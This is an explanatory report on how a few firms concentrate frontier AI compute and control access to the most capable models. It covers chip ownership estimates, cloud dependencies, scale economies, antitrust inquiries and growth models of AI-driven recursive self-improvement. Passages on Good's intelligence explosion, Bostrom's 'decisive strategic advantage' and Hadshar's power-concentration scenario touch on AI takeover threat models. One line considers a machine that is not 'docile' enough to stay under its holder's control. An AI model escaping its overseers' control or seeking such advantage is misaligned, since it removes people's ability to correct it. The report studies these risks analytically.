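# Concentration of AI capability in a few firms and control over access to the most capable systems

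## What the gatekeeping scenario claims and where it comes from

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which researchers call frontier models. These companies increasingly use their own models to help design, test and train the next ones. In the gatekeeping scenario, these two facts reinforce each other. The number of developers stays small, their systems speed up the building of better ones, and everyone else, from hospitals to foreign governments, can use the most advanced systems only with permission. The developers, or the governments with authority over them, set the terms of that permission and can change them.

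### What it takes to build and run a model

A developer trains a frontier model by running very large amounts of data through a program that gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the technical inputs, all of which depend on skilled people. Once the model is trained, answering a single request takes very little compute compared with training, and one copy of the model may need only a few dozen specialised chips. But a popular service runs many copies at once, and Sastry and colleagues conclude that most AI compute goes to running models rather than training them. A company that obtained a frontier model for free would still need a data centre to offer it to the public.

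AI services depend on a chain of four kinds of business. Chip makers come first, and one of them, Taiwan's TSMC, produces the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Data-centre owners buy those chips by the tens of thousands. The largest owners, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle), use much of the compute themselves, and most also rent it out. Developers train models on this compute, and other firms build products on those models. For example, a start-up selling a legal research tool passes its customer's question to a developer's model and pays for each answer.

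In practice the layers overlap. Google owns data centres, trains frontier models and sells products made with them, and when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, most other major developers of large models had a compute partnership with a hyperscaler. The overlap most hurts start-ups that build on the models. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, objects that the companies supplying start-ups with models also compete with them and can "pull the plug at will". Chip makers and data-centre owners can also refuse to sell or rent, but the scenario is mostly about developers' power to refuse access to their models.

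How much of that power a developer keeps depends on how it releases the model. Under hosted access, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send their requests over the internet. The developer can log or decline requests, raise the price, or close an account. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) compares such systems to nuclear power, in that the owner leases access and keeps control. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Anyone can download the weights, retrain them, build them into other software and pass them on, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes.

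*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of releasing or withholding weights, says that hosted access lets the provider monitor use and withdraw access. Hosted access can also expose users' prompts to the provider and shut people out through price or eligibility rules. Open weights remove those obstacles for legitimate and malicious users alike, but running the models still requires chips, so users who no longer depend on the developer may still depend on a data-centre owner.

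### When a developer becomes a gatekeeper

In this report, a gatekeeper is a party that can decide who uses a capability for which others have no close substitute. A developer is a gatekeeper only if five conditions hold at once. These conditions come from this report's own analysis and are tested in later sections.

1. The capability matters. People must need it for something important, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. Exclusive control of a slightly better chatbot gives its owner little leverage.
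2. Few parties hold it. One is enough. So is a small group whose members all turn away the same customers, whether by agreement or because a government has told them to.
3. Others cannot soon reproduce it. If a rival will sell the same thing to anyone in two months, the gate is short-lived, though two months may be plenty for someone with a list of unpatched systems.
4. The holder can exclude users. Hosted access makes this easy, and publishing the weights ends it.
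5. Users cannot do without it. Last year's model, an open-weight model or a team of human specialists may do the job well enough, at a price the user can bear.

Whether a company is a gatekeeper can depend on the capability and the user. The same company might be a gatekeeper for advanced cybersecurity work and an ordinary competitor in translation. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* addresses a slightly different question, whether restriction slows attackers more than defenders, but its procedure is useful here. The procedure is to estimate, for each group of users, how long it would take that group to get an adequate substitute. A state agency, a criminal organisation or a rich competitor may be able to steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train its own model on the hosted model's outputs (distillation). A small hospital's IT department can do none of this. Access restrictions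 therefore probably work best against the people with the fewest resources, which weakens the argument for them as a barrier to dangerous actors.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the scenario is the idea that a machine could design its successor, which the British statistician I. J. Good raised in a 1962 essay. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", they could educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its standard form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities,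 such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good wrote that the first such machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this condition, though Gizmodo reprints it. The gatekeeping scenario likewise assumes that the systems mostly do what their holders want. If the machine is not docile, its developer does not meaningfully control access to it, and the problem is different and arguably worse. Good's reasoning is about machines designing better machines and does not consider who holds them.

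In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He thought the answer depended largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman. If the transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

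Bostrom's intermediate case is the most relevant to present arguments. Suppose the transition takes a year, with nine months of slow progress until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, then three months of very fast progress. A rival starts six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months away from the point where its own progress speeds up. The calendar lag is still six months, but the capability gap, the difference between what the two systems can do, has become enormous.

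Bostrom also described how followers narrow a leader's advantage. They copy, spy and poach staff, and it helps them just to learn that something is possible. In six strategically important Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and the satellite, the second superpower trailed the first by about one month to five years. Bostrom also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the US military, which answered to an elected government. A developer today might similarly turn out to answer to the state.

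The AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the leap to domination in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book. He considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousand-fold, the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at ten-thousand-fold it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. People still disagree along roughly these lines.

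Good and Bostrom wrote about what a system could do, while Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, several universities and a number of policy institutes, examined the inputs needed to build one. Others can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object with limited throughput, so two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time, and whoever possesses the chip can shut others out by means as crude as unplugging it from the network or the power supply. Chips are also countable, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues present this as an opportunity for public policy, since governments could use compute to observe AI development, steer it and enforce rules. They also list centralisation of power among the risks of doing so badly.

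The same physical facts help a private owner as much as a regulator. But Sastry and colleagues group trained models with data and algorithms, as easy to share and hard to control. A finished frontier model is a file, and its developer can exclude people from it only by guarding that file and serving the model from controlled machines. A theft or leak could therefore quickly end an exclusivity that cost billions to create.

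By 2025 the idea was established in writing on AI risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, class power concentration as a systemic risk, which can arise from how AI fits into society even if no single system behaves badly. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, combined earlier ideas into one story. A fictional company automates AI research in 2029 and pulls ahead, and rivals follow within months. The US government merges the country's projects under a council of officials and executives. By 2032 only people with connections to the council or the major AI companies have the most advanced tools, and most citizens use limited consumer versions. Hadshar calls the story stylised and says it could be prevented if the intelligence explosion never comes or fizzles, or if commercial competition keeps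 putting better models in everyone's hands.

The tone changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and restricted access to it. Leicht's *Cut Off* (2026) warned middle-sized countries against strategies that depend on merely good-enough models, because economic and security constraints would soon limit access to the frontier. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treated the restriction as part of a growing pattern in the industry. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* put a small group of US firms two months ahead by late May. In July the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), described a drift toward a "permissioned frontier", in which the best scientists can reach the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive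 labs. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay from the same month, accepted that concentration could be the default path but denied that it was inevitable, and rejected the idea that only the government and a few labs should have advanced AI.

These are essays, mostly written within weeks of the events they discuss. They are good evidence that a thought experiment had become an active policy dispute, but much weaker evidence that all five conditions hold for anyone.

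### Market share, access and power

Much of this writing conflates three claims: that a few companies have most of the market, that they control who can use the technology, and that they hold power over society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a definition of "power centralization" that includes concentrated power, concentrated resources, access to powerful systems and the resulting inequality. Such a broad definition may be reasonable for a survey that has to rank many risks, but it makes the term hard to use as evidence, because someone can agree with the definition while thinking of only one of its parts.

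Market share is the easiest to document. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, which let one company's software call another's model. The figure supports the paper's point that a failure at one of these services could affect a great many companies at once. It is little evidence of a power to exclude, because that depends on what customers could get if a firm refused them, and market share only measures what they bought. A customer turned away by one of the three can go to the other two, or download an open-weight model and lose some quality.

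A developer can also have complete control over access to a model without any market share, if it keeps the model entirely for its own use and sells nothing. And a market with many competitors does not guarantee that people can escape a bad decision. An employee whose manager has installed a monitoring system, for example, cannot switch to a competing product. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that concentrated power does most harm where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review.

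Control over access to AI does not by itself give a firm power over society. As Hadshar concedes, having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, and people who are powerful today will fight to stay so. Hadshar proposes three routes, each of which needs its own evidence: using AI to seize institutions outright, growing rich enough to influence or bypass them, and eroding the public's ability to see what is happening and organise against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires anyone who claims that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. One of those means is force, which a government could use against a developer's data centres on its territory. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano thought it significantly more likely that an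 economically dominant firm would have its assets confiscated than that it would start seizing other people's.

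## Why computing power and frontier models are held by few firms

A developer can control access to a capability only while few others have it, and how many others could have it depends first on computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, has the most detailed public estimates of how many AI chips exist and which companies own and use them. The companies that use the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, decide who may use their models but rent nearly all the machines those models run on, so the owners of the machines have power over them too.

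### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had about a quarter and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. The seventh generation of Google's own AI chip, the TPU, can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on theoretical maximum speeds, and real performance varies with the task.

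Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by starting with the revenue that chip makers report, then dividing the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. For uncertain inputs, the researchers run the calculation many times with values drawn from a plausible range and report the median. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, which Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch cites, estimated at more than 100,000 in 2024. Epoch also puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "other" category that it has not broken down. It has published two versions of the five hyperscalers' share, which differ by a few points but both show an increase. The version in one of its newsletters is about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%.

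### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. These three and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta are the five developers with the most compute, and together they probably used less than half of the total.

Much of that uncertainty is about how many chips were running. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

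In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a separate estimate for each developer. (xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had by then become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI.)

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
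| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

The five median estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million working H100-equivalents. If the total were 12 million, the share would be about half, although Google and Meta would also have fewer working chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for 3.5 million, which is 22% of the larger total or 30% of the smaller one. The newer estimates therefore agree with the May ones.

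Estimates of how many AI chips firms hold vary a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this capacity to estimate the number of chips, based on Nvidia's sales mix and the power each type of chip draws. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, gives nearly the same number.

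The main evidence for Anthropic's computing power is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. Epoch widens the error range because such a source may be biased. For DeepMind, Epoch starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. The 46% is based partly on Google's statement that about half its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and otherwise on educated guesses. OpenAI almost certainly had more compute than Anthropic, but it is unclear whether it had more than DeepMind.

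More than half of the world's AI compute was probably used for something other than frontier models. Meta uses large models to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and other companies run image generators, biology models or less advanced language models. In principle, a newcomer could rent some of this capacity and train a frontier model. But hyperscalers own most of the chips and can reassign them to their own laboratories more easily than a newcomer can outbid the hyperscalers for them. Meta seems to have begun reassigning chips this way in late 2025.

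Spending has since grown quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with about $6.8 billion in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing power, since Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% in 2026.

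### Renting from investors and rivals

Several of the companies that rent chips to AI developers also invest in those developers or compete with them. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and Google also competes with it through DeepMind. The investment firm InterCapital describes an April 2026 deal in which Amazon committed up to $25 billion of additional equity and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, so Amazon will receive several times its investment back in cloud fees if Anthropic can pay.

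A cloud provider could use its control over computing power to harm an AI developer that is both its customer and its competitor. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper on competition in AI, pointed to Microsoft, which had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI, was its exclusive cloud provider, and was developing competing models. They thought Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI.

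So far the largest developers have responded by renting computing power from more suppliers. OpenAI now also has agreements with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic added CoreWeave and later agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with four or five suppliers can survive losing one, though it might not recover quickly, while a start-up with a single cloud contract lacks that protection.

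Amazon also depends on Anthropic as a customer. Amazon designs an AI chip called Trainium, and Epoch AI calculates that if second-generation Trainium chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic was using around 58% of all the chips of that generation. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size, so abruptly refusing to supply Anthropic would hurt both companies. Amazon's leverage seems to me more likely to take the form of slower pressure, such as higher prices at renewal or a later place in the queue for new chips.

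Cloud companies also sell the developers' models to their own customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models, and these sales brought in perhaps $1 billion in 2025, or 20 to 25% of what Anthropic earned from running its models. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers, OpenAI has no operational control over the machines, and it has received no share of the revenue since the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. The cloud provider may therefore be the company that can close the account of a customer who uses a model this way.

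Renting computing power on this scale also limits how selective a developer can be about its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on its listing documents. Its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out. A company with those bills has a strong reason to sell access widely, at least until it finds a more profitable use for the chips.

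### The narrow points upstream

Further up the supply chain, there are even fewer companies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Korinek and Vipra cite a much higher estimate, 98% in early 2024, but it covers only graphics processors for data centres and excludes chips such as Google's TPUs. TPUs are becoming a serious alternative. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, doubled its shipments to 2 million H100-equivalents between the second and third quarters of 2026.

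Nvidia and its main competitors design their own chips, but TSMC manufactures the leading designs for all of them. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in the latest figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from 52% in early 2024.

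In a shortage, these suppliers decide whose orders to fill first, although none of them decides who may use a finished model. A large customer that can commit years ahead is likely to do better than a small one. The shortage may well last. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the world's capacity to generate AI text was growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grew about tenfold, in an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

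### Why costs favour large developers

Many expensive industries have many firms, so the cost of chips alone does not explain why there are so few frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra begin their explanation with three kinds of cost: a very large sum to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each area of use, and a small amount each time someone uses it. The training cost is the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the average cost of a request falls as use grows.

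Suppose, purely for illustration, that training costs $1 billion and each request costs 1 cent to answer.

| Requests answered | Training cost per request | Running cost per request | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 cents | 1 cent | 11 cents |
| 100 billion | 1 cent | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | 1.1 cents |

Because of economies of scale, a developer answering a trillion requests can charge 2 cents for each and take in nearly twice what it spends, while a competitor answering 10 billion would lose 9 cents per request at that price. Size matters much less once a developer is big. Growing from 10 billion to 100 billion requests saves 9 cents per request, but growing from 100 billion to a trillion saves less than 1 cent.

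Korinek and Vipra also describe economies of scope. One model can correct an essay, find an error in a program and give health advice, and each additional use adds only the cost of adapting the model. A company that wants to serve only hospitals must either recover the full cost of training its own model from them or build on someone else's model, and most will choose the second option.

The number of developers that can survive depends on how training costs compare with the size of the market. If customers together pay $20 billion more than it costs to answer their requests, twenty developers could recover their training costs at $1 billion a model, but only two could at $10 billion. Korinek and Vipra see rising training costs as a force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. But if the market also grows tenfold, it could again support twenty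 developers, and in 2024 they thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

Demand has since kept up well. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the five months to May 2026.

AI has economies of scale, but they are probably weaker than in ordinary software, because each additional user of an AI service needs more chip time, whereas another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and the other half for research and training.

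### Users, data and tipping

Many digital markets began with many competitors and ended with one or two dominant firms, a process economists call tipping. According to Korinek and Vipra, a first mover usually attracts a rush of entrants, all of them lose money for years, and the few that survive charge monopoly prices.

Some of the forces that tipped those earlier markets are weaker in AI. A social network becomes more useful when a person's friends join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from other people using ChatGPT. User data does help, because people's requests and reactions become training material, which improves the model and attracts more users. But Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that the feedback can favour firms that are behind if additional data becomes less useful quickly enough.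 Habit probably protects a leader more than user data does, because customers who have settled on one service need a good reason to switch.

A developer whose internal model is better at programming can also build its next model faster, a feedback loop with no close parallel among the older platforms. Korinek and Vipra think this could let a leader pull steadily further ahead.

The market had not tipped toward a single dominant firm when the paper was written. Its first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This change suggests that a lead in any one year may not last.

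### Integration along the supply chain

A company can also gain an advantage by combining stages of the supply chain, as Google does from chip design to Gmail and its office software. Korinek and Vipra warn that a vertically integrated company may deny competitors an input they need or keep them from reaching customers. Data is one such input. Google and Meta train on material from their own platforms, while data-rich companies have restricted the programs that collect web pages for other developers. Integration can also lower prices, because one company adds a single profit margin where several suppliers would each add their own, and it reduces the risk that a supplier exploits a customer's dependence on it.

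Competition authorities noticed these links early. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission pointed to uneven control over data, talent and computing power. In January 2024, it opened an inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The US Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that helps customers use their chips more efficiently, and was reportedly concerned about how Nvidia allocates its products.

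Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified three risks in 2024: firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, companies already strong in consumer or business markets might distort competition in models, and partnerships might extend the power of already dominant firms. That July, the three authorities and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement raising similar concerns. Korinek and Vipra describe only warnings and inquiries. The authorities had not found that any of these partnerships had broken the law.

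### How far the leaders' share could grow

OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if two firms with 20% quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would grow by a factor of 4/3 a year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

That gives 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share doubles in about 2.4 years.

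Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and small changes in the growth rates alter it greatly. According to Epoch's November 2026 figures, world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the two firms' share doubles in 1.6 years if they still quadruple their compute each year, but takes almost five years to double if they only triple it. Spending grew threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, but this does not show which case is closer to the truth, because the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps changing.

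Whatever the growth rates, two firms can expand their compute faster than chip production only briefly, until they are taking most of the new chips. Epoch estimates that sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

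Google and Meta, which together hold about a third of the world's AI compute, are a further obstacle. If Google and Meta kept that share, OpenAI and Anthropic could not reach 80% without renting a large part of it, and both owners need compute for their own frontier laboratories. It is more likely that four or five developers will together use most of the world's AI compute. A customer turned away by one developer would be much better off with four or five in the market than with two, unless they all turned away the same people.

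### What pulls the other way

New developers with enough money can still build frontier models. Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding. xAI's later history is less encouraging, since by 2026 it was renting out its first large data centre to Anthropic.

Meta is the latest to try. It spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and in October 2026 it released Muse Wonder and a more capable version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta earns enough from advertising to keep trying, and few other companies have that kind of income.

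Staff take knowledge with them when they move between developers, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But Korinek and Vipra observe that researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so an entrant usually has to pay more to attract them. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller developer, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Such hiring spreads know-how among rich companies and can leave small ones without most of their staff.

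Catching up with an older model, however, keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could now carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. Companies that could never afford to build a frontier model can therefore offer models that match the frontier models of some time ago, and developers of open-weight models let people download theirs.

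Finally, the leading firms depend on outside funding. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, so they would need to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Developers depend on outside funding even more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, but concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

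Anthropic could borrow so much partly because two of its suppliers, Broadcom and Google, backed the borrowing, and a new developer without such backers could not expect the same terms. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of this. Lenders charged 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that promise, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion, although the order of repayment explains part of the difference. Google gave similar support for the rent on five data centres, which accounted for the other $15.2 billion.

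Epoch published that analysis in August 2026, before AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn. If capital becomes scarce, the leaders will probably have to buy compute more slowly, making the growth calculation above even less realistic. But the shortage could also produce the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra describe. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, and could outlast competitors that need to raise money every year.

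## How AI that builds its successors could widen a lead

A developer that can't buy many more chips than its rivals can still pull ahead by getting more out of the chips it has. Finding such improvements used to depend on how many good researchers it employed. Once its own models can do part of the research, each better model also adds to the research capacity available for building the next one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. This is the main reason to think that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in AI, even though it would matter little in most industries.

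### From a better model to the next one

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. First, a more capable model supplies more research labour, because the developer can run more copies of it or give each copy harder work. Second, the extra labour has to become extra research effort, which also requires experiments run on chips. Third, that effort has to produce a better model, which gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. The loop accelerates only if the gains persist through all three stages.

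A model that is good at finding faults in training code could cut the time researchers lose to a failed run from a week to a day, letting them test more ideas each month. If one of those ideas made training cheaper, the developer could spend the savings on a larger model, which would be even better at finding faults.

Improving an AI model takes many steps, though, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists some of them: people design an improvement, write tests for it, build the systems to try it at scale, catch bugs, and fit the successful ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so very fast coding does not make research equally fast. An example in the discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, assumes that half of a researcher's time goes to non-coding work that code cannot replace. Even instant, free code would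 then at most double the researcher's output.

Better software and more chips both improve a model, but software can do so much faster. If a new method halves the compute needed for each answer, the developer can run twice as many copies the same day. Adding chips takes months or years, because TSMC has to make them and data centres have to be built and powered. AI could help to design chips too, but manufacturing would still limit how quickly they became available. Arguments that a lead could widen suddenly are therefore mostly about software improving over a period of months, while the stock of chips changes little.

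Better software can add research labour by getting more research out of each unit of compute or by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these two effects separately and assumes that a surplus of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another. If AI could do everything except choose which experiments to run, the people choosing them would largely determine how fast the research went.

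### The growth model

Economists describe the loop with a short equation. Let *A* be the level of a developer's software, so that doubling *A* lets it get the same results from half the compute. Let *E* be research effort and *g* the rate at which *A* grows:

*g* ∝ *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces progress at half the original rate once software has improved fourfold.

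While people do the research, *E* grows about as fast as a company can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, since better software lets the same chips do more research. Putting *A* in place of *E* gives:

*g* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers often write this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, with 1 as the dividing line. The table shows how the pace changes for three invented pairs of values.

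| λ | β | *r* | Pace once software is 2 times better | Pace once software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.90 times the starting pace | 0.35 times |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.23 times | 8 times |

If *r* is slightly above 1, progress accelerates fairly gently, and software has to improve a thousandfold before the pace doubles. This acceleration is separate from the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research. A developer could become several times faster then and slow down from that point on.

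Davidson and Houlden (2025), in a paper for the research group Forethought, built a simulation on this model. Its three main parameters are the initial speed-up, *r*, and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve. Without such limits, the equation eventually gives infinite growth for any *r* above 1. They put *r* between about 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They guessed that the loop had a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one.

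That range for *r* is consistent with both progress that soon fizzles out and progress that keeps accelerating, so the central value is weak evidence for either outcome. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, similarly write that earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues allow for an *r* above 1, but that the evidence is imperfect and varies by context.

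### Whether scarce compute for experiments blocks the loop

The simple model assumes that research effort rises in step with AI labour. But AI researchers still have to test new training methods, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many trials. How much this limits research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, careful thought can largely make up for missing experiments, but if it is below 1, extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing.

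Suppose that labour and experiment compute start at 1 each and carry equal weight. If only labour grows, research effort rises as follows:

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, an infinite number of AI researchers would do the work of only two ordinary research teams. Whitfill and Wu show that whenever σ is below 1, an intelligence explosion with fixed compute requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human research team that never grew could also set off an explosion.

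The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If firms responded by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The first version of the analysis gave a σ of 2.58, which is high enough that limited compute would not stop the loop.

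The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute and assumes that useful experiments must be near the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even as compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more experiments.

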